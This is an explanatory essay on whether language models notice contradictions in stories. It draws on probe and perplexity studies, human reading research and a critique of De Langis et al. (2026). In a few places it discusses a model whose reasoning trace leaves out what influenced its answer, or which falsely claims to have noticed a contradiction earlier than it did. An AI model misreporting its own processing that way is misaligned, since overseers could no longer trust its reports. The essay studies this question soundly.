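# Do reasoning models know when a text contradicts itself? Evidence from ratings, reasoning traces and self-reports

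## What would it take for a language model to notice a contradiction and know that it had?

Psychologists who study reading often test people with short stories that contradict themselves. In one, Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, but a little later she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is given the same story and rates its coherence as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

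That answer has several possible causes. The model may not have connected the burger with Mary's vegetarianism, or it may have made the connection without that affecting its rating. It may also have treated the contradiction as a minor flaw in an otherwise coherent story, or assumed that Mary had given up her diet. The rating looks the same in every case. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel et al., 2026) raises the most puzzling of these possibilities, that a model can react internally to the cheeseburger and still rate the story as coherent.

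They study it with paired stories. In the other version of Mary's story, she never worried about her diet and saw no reason to eat nutritious foods. Both versions have the same introduction, the same ending and the same target sentence about the cheeseburger. That sentence fits the earlier text in one version and conflicts with it in the other. If a model handles the target sentence differently in the two versions, the difference must come from what it processed before.

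Asking whether the model is "aware" of the contradiction involves several separate questions. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how language models work and what researchers can measure inside them.

### Predicting text and answering questions

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

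A model produces a coherence rating in the same way. It receives the story and the question as one piece of text and continues it with the token "6". Nothing in this procedure requires the model to check the story for conflicts before it produces a number.

A language model turns text into probabilities by computing intermediate numbers called activations. Most current models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these lists as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to. Some components, called attention heads, carry information from one token's position to another, while others transform the information at a single position. By the time the model has processed "cheeseburger",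 attention may have brought in information from "vegetarian", many sentences earlier. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the conflict can affect the activations only at the target sentence or after it.

A reasoning-tuned model (or reasoning model) writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers, whereas other models may give a rating directly. The practice began as a way of prompting ordinary models. People found that when they showed a model examples with worked steps, it wrote steps of its own and did better at mathematics and logic. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) traces the name "reasoning models" to later systems that developers trained to produce such chains of thought. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the successful ones are made more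 likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method suits mathematics because a program, rather than a person, can grade the answer by comparing it with a known solution. Developers also train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, a shortcut called distillation.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a reasoning model's output as a series of reasoning tokens followed by a series of answer tokens, both of which the model still produces by ordinary next-token prediction. In many models, a special marker separates the two. But the reasoning trace changes what the model can do with Mary's story. If the model writes that a vegetarian would not order a cheeseburger, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rating.

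Training, however, usually rewards a model for the quality of its final answer, which doesn't directly encourage the model to mention everything that influenced that answer. A trace that doesn't mention a contradiction is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't detect one. A program also can't easily check whether a story is coherent, so skill at spotting Mary's lapse would have to carry over from training on other tasks.

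### Measuring surprise

Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a model finds a stretch of text. For a text of *n* tokens, Jurafsky and Martin define it as

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after seeing everything before it. The formula turns each probability upside down, multiplies the results and takes the *n*th root, so that long texts do not score higher merely for being long. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

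Take the words "ordered a cheeseburger", count each as one token, and invent some probabilities:

- Mary eats anything: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4.
- Mary is a vegetarian: 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, so perplexity = (2 × 4 × 64)^(1/3) = 8.

On one reading of these figures, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens in one case and eight in the other. Only "cheeseburger" became less probable, which was enough to double the phrase's score. Comparing the two versions within one model is sound because the words are identical, but comparing raw scores between models is riskier because different models may split the same sentence into different tokens.

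A high perplexity shows that a model assigned the words a low probability, but not that it detected a contradiction. A sentence in which Mary found a diamond ring in her salad would also have a high perplexity, even though the story would still make sense. The researcher, rather than the model, calculates the score. When a model processes a prompt, it computes predictions for tokens that are already there, and the program normally discards those predictions. The model therefore can't look up how surprising the cheeseburger was, although its activations may carry some trace of the surprise.

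### Reading the activations with a probe

The other common instrument is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For contradictions the procedure runs as follows. Researchers feed many paired stories through a model and save the activations at one layer, at the last token of the target sentence. They label each set of activations "consistent" or "inconsistent". Then they fit a weight for every number in the list, so that the weighted sum

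$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out positive for the inconsistent stories and negative for the consistent ones. Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A probe of this form is linear, because it only weighs and adds. The test is whether it classifies stories that it did not see in training. De Langis and colleagues kept both versions of a story together when they divided their material, so that a probe never trained on one Mary and then faced the other.

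Testing on new stories is important because the two versions of a story contain different words. Attention carries information about those words forward, so the activations at "cheeseburger" will differ between the versions whether or not the model registers the conflict. A difference is evidence that the model registers the conflict only if it recurs across stories. The vegetarian's cheeseburger and, say, a rainstorm in the desert must shift the activations in a similar direction.

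If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of story, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's main limitations. Researchers train the probe after they have trained the model, so the probe's success doesn't show what the model does with the same activations when it writes a rating. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the activations, so activations can contain information that no later computation uses.

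A probe also relies on information that the model lacks, because researchers choose which token it reads and label which training stories contain a conflict. And it may detect something that merely accompanies contradictions, such as surprise.

Researchers can partly address these problems. They can train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, and if it does nearly as well, the first one may have succeeded by memorising. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations. They can erase the direction that the probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the rating of Mary's story rose, the erased information had probably been holding it down, provided that the erasure left everything else intact. If the rating did not change, the model might still use the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may hold the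 same information in more than one place. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent either, since the model may hold it in a form that weighting and adding activations cannot recover.

### Five achievements

With these tools at hand, "noticing the contradiction" divides into five achievements.

| Achievement | What it would look like with Mary | What the judgement is about |
|---|---|---|
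| Registering the conflict | Activations or probabilities at the cheeseburger sentence differ between the two versions, in a way that recurs across stories | No judgement yet |
| Letting it affect a rating | The vegetarian version gets a 3 and the other version a 6 | The text |
| Flagging it | The trace or the answer includes a statement that something in the story is inconsistent | The text |
| Explaining it correctly | The model names the ten years of vegetarianism and the cheeseburger, and states that they conflict | The text |
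| Reporting that one noticed it | The model states that it noticed the conflict as it processed the story | The model itself |

A model that reliably rates the two versions differently must have different activations for them somewhere, since it computes the rating from its activations. The activations can also differ without changing the rating. Apart from this dependence, the five items in the table depend on each other less than their order suggests. A model can lower its rating without any explanation. It can write in its trace that the cheeseburger is odd and still give a 6. It can also report an inconsistency but misidentify it, for instance by writing that a vegetarian would never go to a restaurant.

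A single reply is weak evidence at any of these stages. A rating of 3 for the vegetarian version is uninformative if the other version also gets a 3. A model that calls every story inconsistent will flag Mary's too, and this habit is detectable only on the consistent version, where the same answer is a false alarm. A correct explanation is harder to produce by luck, because it has to identify two particular passages in the story.

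Anyone can check the claim "The story contradicts itself" by reading the story. But whether "I noticed the contradiction when I got to the cheeseburger" is true depends on what happened inside the model. The model still has access to the whole story when it is questioned, so it can find the contradiction only then and claim to have noticed it earlier. Its explanation of the contradiction would be correct, but its report of when it noticed would be false. A model could also deny having noticed anything even though the contradiction had changed its activations and lowered its rating.

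Psychologists make a similar distinction. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* distinguishes type 1 judgements, which are about the state of the world, from type 2 judgements, which are about one's own performance. Deciding whether Mary's story is consistent is a type 1 judgement, and estimating how likely that decision is to be right is a type 2 judgement. Whether one noticed the conflict while reading is also a question about oneself, but it concerns a past process, and there is no known correct answer to check the response against.

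### Metacognition and introspection

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own cognitive processes. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described it as having two levels, one that does the work and one that supervises it. The supervising level monitors by receiving information about the work, and controls by sending back decisions about how to proceed. Monitoring can occur without control, as when a reader senses that something is off at the cheeseburger but reads on instead of turning back a page.

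Research on language models uses the word "metacognition" more freely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition, and many of the papers they surveyed apply the term to any model that reviews and revises its own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly suggests asking of each finding what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result guides what the system does next. A model that writes "wait, isn't she a vegetarian?" in its reasoning trace may only be checking the story, rather than its own reasoning.

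De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may rate contradictory stories highly because they lack the metacognition needed to turn an internal detection of the contradiction into a rating. But a rating is a judgement about the story, and it isn't obvious that a model must represent the fact that it has detected a contradiction in order to make that judgement. The rating would also be high if the detection didn't feed into the computation that produces the rating.

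Introspection is narrower than metacognition. It means reporting one's own internal states on the basis of those states. A plausible account with some other basis does not qualify, even if it happens to be true. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model uses its internal states to classify the sentiment of a text, and nobody takes this as a sign that it introspects. Likewise, correctly flagging the contradiction about Mary's cheeseburger is no evidence of introspection. A claim to have noticed the contradiction might be, if it depended on what had happened inside the model and if an outsider with only the story could not have arrived at it equally well.

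The question is which of the five achievements researchers have shown in language models, especially reasoning-tuned ones, and by what test. Researchers can test ratings, flags and explanations using only the model's replies. To test whether a model registers a contradiction, they need its activations or token probabilities, and researchers outside the companies generally cannot access the activations of the leading commercial systems. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A model's report of having noticed is the hardest to test, because researchers need both the reply and independent evidence of what happened inside the model.

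## What do human readers notice, and what do they report?

Psychologists had trouble separating noticing from reporting long before language models existed. In the 1970s they became interested in comprehension monitoring, which is how readers check whether they understand a text. Researchers couldn't observe this checking directly, so they used the error-detection paradigm, in which an experimenter puts an inconsistency into a passage and sees whether a reader mentions it. If the reader says nothing, the experimenter counts this as a failure of monitoring.

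Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave elementary school children essays that contradicted themselves, and even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable proportion of them as comprehensible. Yet the children could recall the facts when asked, were capable of drawing the necessary inferences, and were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter. In later studies, she had children repeat sentences to keep both halves of a contradiction in mind, and warned them that there was a problem. Markman concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store both statements, draw any inference that brings them into conflict, hold them in working memory and compare them. Third- to sixth-graders can do all this but don't do it spontaneously.

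Other researchers attribute missed contradictions more to memory. In the experiments in *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, children's failures were associated more with incomplete recall of the conflicting statements than with difficulty comparing them.

### A ladder of questions

In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Winograd and Johnston (1980) examined whether poor readers would catch more errors if they had help working out what a passage was about. They ended up seriously doubting the error detection method itself.

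Twenty sixth-graders took part, nine who scored above the national median in reading and eleven below it. Each child read four paragraphs of ten sentences, two set at a circus and two in a church. The paragraphs were deliberately vague and named the setting only once, in the sixth sentence. The eighth sentence did not fit the setting. In a circus paragraph, the mother's best dish falls off the dinner table and breaks, and in a church paragraph, a batter hits a home run. In one of the two sessions, before reading, the children looked at a picture of two children approaching a circus or church and described what the two might see there.

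To make criticism easier, the experimenters said that other sixth-graders had written the stories and asked the children to act as consultants. Each child read a paragraph twice, silently. If the child didn't mention the odd sentence, the experimenter asked questions from a fixed list, in order, until the child did. The results of the 80 readings were as follows.

| When the child mentioned the odd sentence | Readings |
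|---|---|
| During reading, before any question | 33 |
| "Any comments?" | 15 |
| "Do you have any questions?" | 2 |
| "What did you think about the story?" | 3 |
| "Did everything make sense?" | 5 |
| "Could fifth graders understand everything?" | 0 |
| "Could you answer questions about it?" | 0 |
| "Would you change anything in the story?" | 1 |
| "Does everything sound all right?" | 0 |
| "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" | 5 |
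| "Tell me what the story was about." | 0 |
| Never | 16 |

Counting only unprompted remarks gives a detection rate of 41%. Including answers to the full list of questions raises it to 80% for the same children and stories. The question about sentences that don't fit is especially hard to interpret. In 5 of the 21 readings where the child had still not mentioned the error, the child did so after being asked this question. Those children may have noticed the error earlier without saying so, or the question may have prompted them to look for it.

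Five of the nine good readers and two of the eleven poor readers mentioned all four errors. But these figures depend heavily on one church story, in which a teacher tells the children to put their toys away. Some of the children apparently assumed that this was Sunday school, which would make the sentence perfectly normal. Without that story, eight good readers and five poor ones mentioned all the remaining errors. The preparation had no significant effect overall, but it made performance on this story much worse, especially for the poor readers. Having just imagined a church, the children may have found it easier to imagine a Sunday school inside it. The scoring counts this as a missed error, although it looks more like successful comprehension.

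Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether the children had failed to detect the errors or only failed to mention them. They saw this as the central question, and it was the first and most serious of their five concerns. Most of the children criticised something in the stories, so they weren't just too polite, but admitting that a story makes no sense can seem like admitting that one is a poor reader. Winograd and Johnston listed a dozen possible reasons for a reader's silence. For instance, a reader might expect a later sentence to clear up the problem, or assume the writer made a slip and ignore it.

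Their second concern was that a reader's standard of understanding may differ from the experimenter's. In an earlier study by the psychologist Linda Baker, some students passed over a conflict because they were reading for the main ideas and felt they had grasped them. The third was that errors differ in kind, size and position, so it is hard to generalise from one kind to another. The fourth was about the questions. Being asked ten of them made some children impatient, the more specific ones may have changed what the children thought the task was, and the scoring treated every step down the list as equal.

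Finally, they worried about relying on people's reports of their own thinking. They cited the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and report plausible causes instead. This concern matters little when a child remarks that the home run doesn't belong in a church, but a great deal when a researcher asks whether the child noticed it while reading.

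### What readers do when they reach a conflict

One way to avoid these problems is to record what people do as they read. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) showed 90 college students passages about world history on a computer terminal, one sentence at a time. The students could move forward or back, and the computer timed them.

One paragraph described the economy of early Muslim society. The original mentioned great affluence, then described extensive trade and successful industries. One altered version replaced "affluence" with "poverty" in the first sentence, which then conflicted with the rest of the paragraph. Another version said that the government owned the textile industry, right after a sentence saying that all industries were in private hands.

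Changing the opening sentence gives the cleaner comparison, because readers meet the conflict at the second sentence, which was identical in every version. Students spent an average of 10.7 seconds on that second sentence when it conflicted with the first and 7.4 seconds when the passage had no inconsistency. After reading it, 31% went straight back to the first sentence, compared with 7.5% when the main point was consistent. The smaller conflict, about ownership, also increased reading time, from 6.3 to 9.2 seconds.

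Afterwards, the students saw the paragraphs again and had to pick out the inconsistent sentence, if there was one. They were right only about two-thirds of the time, even though they knew that some passages contained contradictions. Baker and Anderson had warned half of the students before they started reading, but this made no difference to their reading times or their success.

In a follow-up, 36 other students had to explain their choices. Those who picked the right sentence almost always gave the right explanation. But on consistent paragraphs, fewer than 30% of answers were correct. Many students objected that a passage conflicted with something they already believed, such as that Muslim society had no serfs. By the experimenters' standard, these objections were false alarms.

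Students who had spent longer on the inconsistent sentences were no more likely to identify them later. But those who did identify them usually said they had noticed the problem while reading (23 of 30 for the main point and 19 of 22 for the detail). More than 90% of the students who had looked back immediately and later chose the right sentence said the same.

This self-report about a past mental process has some independent evidence to support it, which is unusual in this literature. It still doesn't prove introspection, because a student who remembers pressing the key to go back could infer that something must have seemed wrong. The times also include rereading, so they mix any automatic hesitation with deliberate checking.

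### Missing a contradiction and feeling sure

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, found that readers who miss a contradiction often still think they have understood the text. The researchers told 94 students to search short texts for contradictions and then rate their understanding from 1 to 4. The two contradictory sentences were next to each other at the end of the text. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction and rated their understanding as 3 or 4.

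The researchers varied the amount of context and the wording of the contradiction. Some students read a single paragraph, while others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. In a text about politics, one sentence described "erratic changes" in voters' opinions. The next sentence either referred to "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it, or ended by presenting stability as a new conclusion.

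| Length and wording | Missed, out of 47 | Missed with a rating of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, as known | 5 | 3 |
| One paragraph, as new | 15 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs, as known | 17 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs, as new | 29 | 24 |

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "this stability" makes readers look for what it refers to, which exposes the conflict, whereas readers add the same idea to what they have already read if it is presented as new information. They also propose that readers are confident because they assume they understand until some part of comprehension fails and alerts them.

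The explanation is unlikely to be that longer texts made students more cautious about calling anything a contradiction. In texts without a contradiction, false alarms at the place where it would have been were about as common with three paragraphs (19%) as with one (15%).

In the same counts, students who found the contradiction rated their own comprehension 3 or 4 in 97 of 122 cases (80%), compared with 45 of 66 cases (68%) for those who missed it. This makes sense, because someone who can explain exactly how two sentences conflict has understood them rather well. A high comprehension rating is therefore poor evidence that a reader missed anything. A coherence rating is about the text, but a reader who confuses the two ratings could give an incoherent story a high score because they understood it well.

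### Forgetting one side, or explaining it away

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later tested their recall. Those who had not noticed the contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others had explained the contradiction away, as the children did with the toys in church.

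Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with the construction-integration model, in which readers first activate many ideas from a text and then settle on the ones that support each other. All readers give more weight to statements that seem important, but in the simulation, people who miss contradictions do this too strongly. They commit to an overall interpretation or a prior belief, and a statement that doesn't fit loses so much weight that they don't notice the conflict. A reader convinced that Mary is a strict vegetarian might later not remember the cheeseburger.

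However, the recall test came after the reading, so someone who remembered only one statement may never have compared the two, or may have briefly felt the conflict and resolved it by discarding one of them.

### Judging every sentence

Later research showed a much sharper contrast between how readers behave and what they report. Psychologists now use "validation" to mean checking new text against earlier text and general knowledge. *Validation in Reading Comprehension* describes this as immediate and routine, requiring no deliberate strategy. Much of the evidence comes from the consistency effect, in which people read a sentence more slowly when it conflicts with earlier text.

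In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) tested whether readers become aware of the inconsistencies that slow their reading. In the first experiment, inconsistent target sentences produced the usual slowing, at the target and at the sentence after it. In the second, readers judged whether the target sentences were consistent and missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions. Readers were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, which suggests that they had taken in the relevant facts and could use them when asked. Singer and colleagues conclude that passive validation can detect inconsistencies without readers becoming aware of them.

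Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, also found a high rate of misses when they repeated the judgement task in three online experiments with 180, 276 and 233 adults. In one story, Henry and Arthur watch some men playing cards in a park, but several sentences later Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. After every sentence, participants pressed a key for "consistent" or "inconsistent". They had seen an example of an inconsistency with an explanation, but they missed between 32% and 44% of the conflicts within the text. Pictures of the earlier scene made no difference to the miss rate.

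Participants wrongly flagged only about 5% of the target sentences in consistent stories. Frick and Schüler also used neutral stories, in which the men play an unspecified "game". Arthur's wish to return to the chess game doesn't contradict anything in that version, yet participants called sentences of this kind inconsistent about a quarter of the time, even without a picture. Some of the flags in the inconsistent stories may therefore have been reactions to an unexpected detail rather than to a contradiction.

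Participants who accepted the chess game may have assumed that the men played both games. Frick and Schüler tested this by asking, after all the stories, which game the men had played. For inconsistent stories without pictures in the first experiment, 66% of answers named the first item, such as the card game, 19% named the later one and 12% named both. So participants rarely seem to have assumed that both were true. These answers don't rule out other ways of making sense of the stories, such as assuming that the writer had made a mistake.

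The task also encouraged people to answer "consistent". In the first experiment, each participant judged roughly 300 sentences, only ten of which were inconsistent targets, and both practice stories were consistent. Seven participants pressed "consistent" every time. A general reluctance to flag sentences is a response bias, and it lowers the detection rate regardless of what readers registered.

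### Does slower reading show detection without awareness?

Singer and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, but the contrast between slow reading and missed inconsistencies doesn't establish it, because reading times are averages. Suppose half of the readers notice a conflict and take 600 milliseconds longer, while the other half notice nothing and read at their usual speed. The average would rise by 300 milliseconds. An experimenter would find a consistency effect and, in a separate experiment, a detection rate of 50%, even though no reader registered the conflict without being aware of it.

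To exclude this, researchers need both measures from the same person for the same sentence. The crucial result would be that people slow down at sentences they later call consistent. Frick and Schüler timed the judgements, but they regard those times as hard to interpret because they combine reading with deciding, and because participants used a different hand for each answer. Baker and Anderson come closer because they had reading times and identifications from the same students. If only those who noticed the inconsistencies had slowed down, the slower students should have identified more of them, but they didn't. However, the students made their choices while looking at the paragraph again, so those who had missed the conflict the first time had a second chance to find it.

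A missed inconsistency is ambiguous too. The reader may have processed the sentence too shallowly for any conflict to arise. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007) gives the familiar example of people who readily say how many animals Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah's. Or the reader may have briefly doubted the sentence and decided it wasn't worth pressing the key. The reader may also notice the conflict late. The slowing often continues into the next sentence, by which time a participant in the judgement task has already answered and can't change the answer.

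Frick and Schüler take the judgements to mark the threshold at which readers become aware of a conflict. That threshold probably depends on what readers want from the text, and the judgements also depend on how willing readers are to object to it. Still, the experiments show that adults often call a contradictory sentence consistent even when their task is to look for contradictions, so doing the same does not by itself set a language model apart from people.

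## Do models' ratings of stories reflect the incoherence they register?

De Langis and colleagues gave language models the kind of stories that psychologists have given people for decades. They measured what each model registered at the target sentence, then asked it to rate the whole story. They posted a preprint in December 2025 and published a revised version in March 2026. The study is the most direct evidence that a model can register an inconsistency and still rate the story as coherent, though its results don't fully support some of its conclusions.

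### The stories and the models

Eighteen of the story pairs come from *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (Rizzella and O'Brien, 2024), a study of human readers. Most of the scenarios date back to experiments that Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published in 1993. De Langis and colleagues chose these pairs because the human reading times are public. They then wrote seven more pairs with help from the chatbot Claude and revised them with feedback from psychologists, for a total of 25 pairs, or 50 stories.

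In 15 of the pairs, a character acts against an established trait. Mary's cheeseburger is one of these trait-behaviour conflicts. In another, Kim loves dogs and pets every dog she sees, but then runs to hide when she notices one. The other ten pairs contain event-setting conflicts, in which something happens that doesn't suit the scene. For example, the Smiths get caught in a rainstorm while on holiday in the desert, and Tim puts on old faded jeans for dinner at a formal restaurant. Three people independently sorted the stories into the two types and mostly agreed.

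De Langis and colleagues call a text incoherent only if it can't be given one consistent interpretation. Several of their stories don't meet this standard, since it sometimes rains in deserts and people sometimes turn up to restaurants underdressed. A model that rates such a story 5 or 6 out of 7 isn't obviously wrong. Human coherence ratings of the same stories would show how low a sensible rating should be, but the study's only human data are reading times.

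The researchers tested six open-weight models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Four were ordinary models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion. The other two were small reasoning-tuned models: Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that the company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1.

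For the ratings, each model received every story in 30 prompts, which combined three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts that varied the punctuation and spacing. This is sensible because trivial formatting changes can alter a model's answers.

### What the models registered

All six models assigned the target sentence a lower probability, on average, in the inconsistent version. The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' activations, once at the last token of the target sentence and once at the last token of the story. The table shows how accurately each measure separated the inconsistent stories from the consistent ones, where chance is 0.5.

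| Model | Perplexity of target sentence | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.689 | 0.800 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.830 | 0.958 | 0.817 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.772 | 0.842 | 0.625 |

At the target sentence, the two reasoning-tuned models did about as well as the other small models, and the R1-distilled Llama scored exactly the same as the ordinary Llama of its size. If these models later don't rate inconsistent stories lower, it is probably not because the conflict left their activations unchanged.

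With only 50 stories, the lower figures are uncertain. The R1-distilled model's 0.600 at the end of the story amounts to about 30 of the 50 stories, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in ten. The figures at the target sentence are far too high to be explained by chance. However, the researchers report no control probe trained on random labels, and they did not erase the direction the probes found, so these results don't show that the models use this information.

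In the preprint, de Langis and colleagues warned that the internal measures are more vulnerable to confounding than the ratings, because they rely on knowing the target sentence in advance and, for the probes, on labelled training stories. They worried most about confounding from unexpectedness.

### Inconsistent, or only unexpected?

A probe could separate the two versions of Mary's story by detecting only surprise. De Langis and colleagues left this problem to future work in their preprint, but for the published version they added a test with a third type of story, taken from a 1998 study by O'Brien and other psychologists.

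These "qualified" stories contain everything in the inconsistent version plus a passage that removes the contradiction. In Mary's story, her friend Joan had overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is then consistent with the story, even though the reader has just read a lot about vegetarianism.

The researchers trained probes to distinguish between each pair of story types. The first two rows of the table show the results expected if the probes tracked only inconsistency or only unexpectedness, assuming that the qualified cheeseburger is still surprising.

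| | Inconsistent vs consistent | Inconsistent vs qualified | Consistent vs qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if probes track inconsistency | High | High | Near 0.5 |
| Expected if probes track unexpectedness | High | Near 0.5 | High |
| Four small models | 0.80–0.84 | 0.41–0.58 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Two large models | 0.89–0.92 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53–0.54 |

De Langis and colleagues emphasise the middle column. Probes could easily distinguish the story in which a vegetarian has a cheeseburger from the one in which a carefree eater does. But they could barely distinguish the vegetarian's story from one in which Joan had mistaken the woman with the cheeseburger for a vegetarian. The researchers conclude that the models may not represent coherence robustly and may be responding to something associated with it, such as unexpectedness.

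The last column doesn't fit that explanation. If the probes had been picking up surprise, they should have separated the qualified stories from the consistent ones, in which the cheeseburger is no surprise. The probes did not do this in any of the six models. The two large models come closer to the pattern expected for inconsistency, though 0.62 and 0.64 are weak results.

Even if the qualified stories lie somewhere between the other two types, that doesn't fully explain the small models' scores either. Suppose that the activations place every story on a single scale, that each type forms a bell curve of the same width, and that a probe separates consistent from inconsistent stories 84% of the time. If the qualified stories were exactly halfway between the other two types, a probe should separate them from either type about 69% of the time, but the small models' scores are well below that.

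The test may have been too noisy. The reported score for each comparison is from the best layer, which should push the results upwards, yet the R1-distilled Llama's best layer scored only 0.41 at separating inconsistent from qualified stories. All of its layers therefore did worse than guessing, which is more likely to reflect a shortage of stories than anything about the model. A more informative test would use the probe that already separates consistent from inconsistent stories to classify the qualified ones. The perplexity of the cheeseburger sentence in the qualified story would also show whether the sentence was still unexpected.

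People also have some trouble with these stories. Rapp and Kendeou's *Revising what readers know* describes the 1998 experiments, in which the earlier description of a character kept influencing readers' expectations even after the text had qualified it. Psychologists have disputed whether this was an effect of memory or of how the stories were written. Still, if a correction doesn't entirely cancel the original description for human readers, a model whose activations look similar in the qualified and inconsistent versions may be having the same difficulty people do.

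### Rain in the desert and Mary's cheeseburger

De Langis and colleagues also found that the models were more sensitive to event-setting conflicts than to trait-behaviour conflicts. Probes separated the event-setting stories better, and perplexity rose more for them. They reason that a model can detect the conflict in a story about rain in the desert from general knowledge of deserts, but can learn about Mary's diet only from the story. They suggest that models may therefore rely more on general knowledge than on tracking what a story has established.

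The perplexity evidence for this is less clear than it looks. For the 18 original pairs, each cell below shows the average perplexity of the target sentence in the consistent and inconsistent versions, followed by the ratio between them.

| Model | Trait-behaviour | Event-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 (×1.74) | 22.1 → 35.8 (×1.62) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 (×1.86) | 16.0 → 31.3 (×1.96) |
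| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 → 9.3 (×1.49) | 16.4 → 25.1 (×1.53) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 (×2.18) | 14.5 → 27.6 (×1.90) |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 12.1 → 22.3 (×1.84) | 39.8 → 84.3 (×2.12) |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 9.7 → 16.8 (×1.72) | 23.7 → 49.8 (×2.10) |

The target sentences in the event-setting stories were much less probable even without an inconsistency, which inflates the differences in perplexity. If an inconsistency makes every token of a sentence half as probable, the perplexity doubles, which adds 6 points to a sentence that starts at 6 and 16 points to one that starts at 16. When the differences are measured as ratios, the asymmetry almost disappears in two models, reverses in two others, and remains clear only in the two reasoning-tuned models. The probe results are better evidence for an asymmetry, but they come from 10 stories of one type and 15 of the other, and the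 two sets differ in more than the type of conflict.

De Langis and colleagues conclude from Rizzella and O'Brien's reading times that human readers show no such asymmetry. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the target sentences of event-setting stories and 1,914 milliseconds on those of trait-behaviour stories, and the difference was not statistically significant.

But this test showed only that the two types of target sentence take about equally long to read overall. An asymmetry in sensitivity would mean that an inconsistency slows readers *more* in one type of story than in the other. To test for that, researchers have to subtract the reading time for the consistent version from the time for the inconsistent version within each type, then compare the differences. De Langis and colleagues explain that they didn't test this interaction because the human study was not designed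 for it and they had too little data. Rizzella and O'Brien had been studying how readers handle sentences that conflict with a character's future. The test is therefore only weak evidence against an asymmetry.

A study with a more suitable design did find a difference in people. *Differentiating Text-Based and Knowledge-Based Validation Processes during Reading* (van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek, 2021) tracked readers' eye movements over short texts about history. Each text contained a target sentence that was either true or false, and the text before it made that sentence seem either likely or unlikely. For instance, a text about the Statue of Liberty described either successful fundraising or severe financial difficulties, then stated either that France had delivered the statue to the United States or that it had not.

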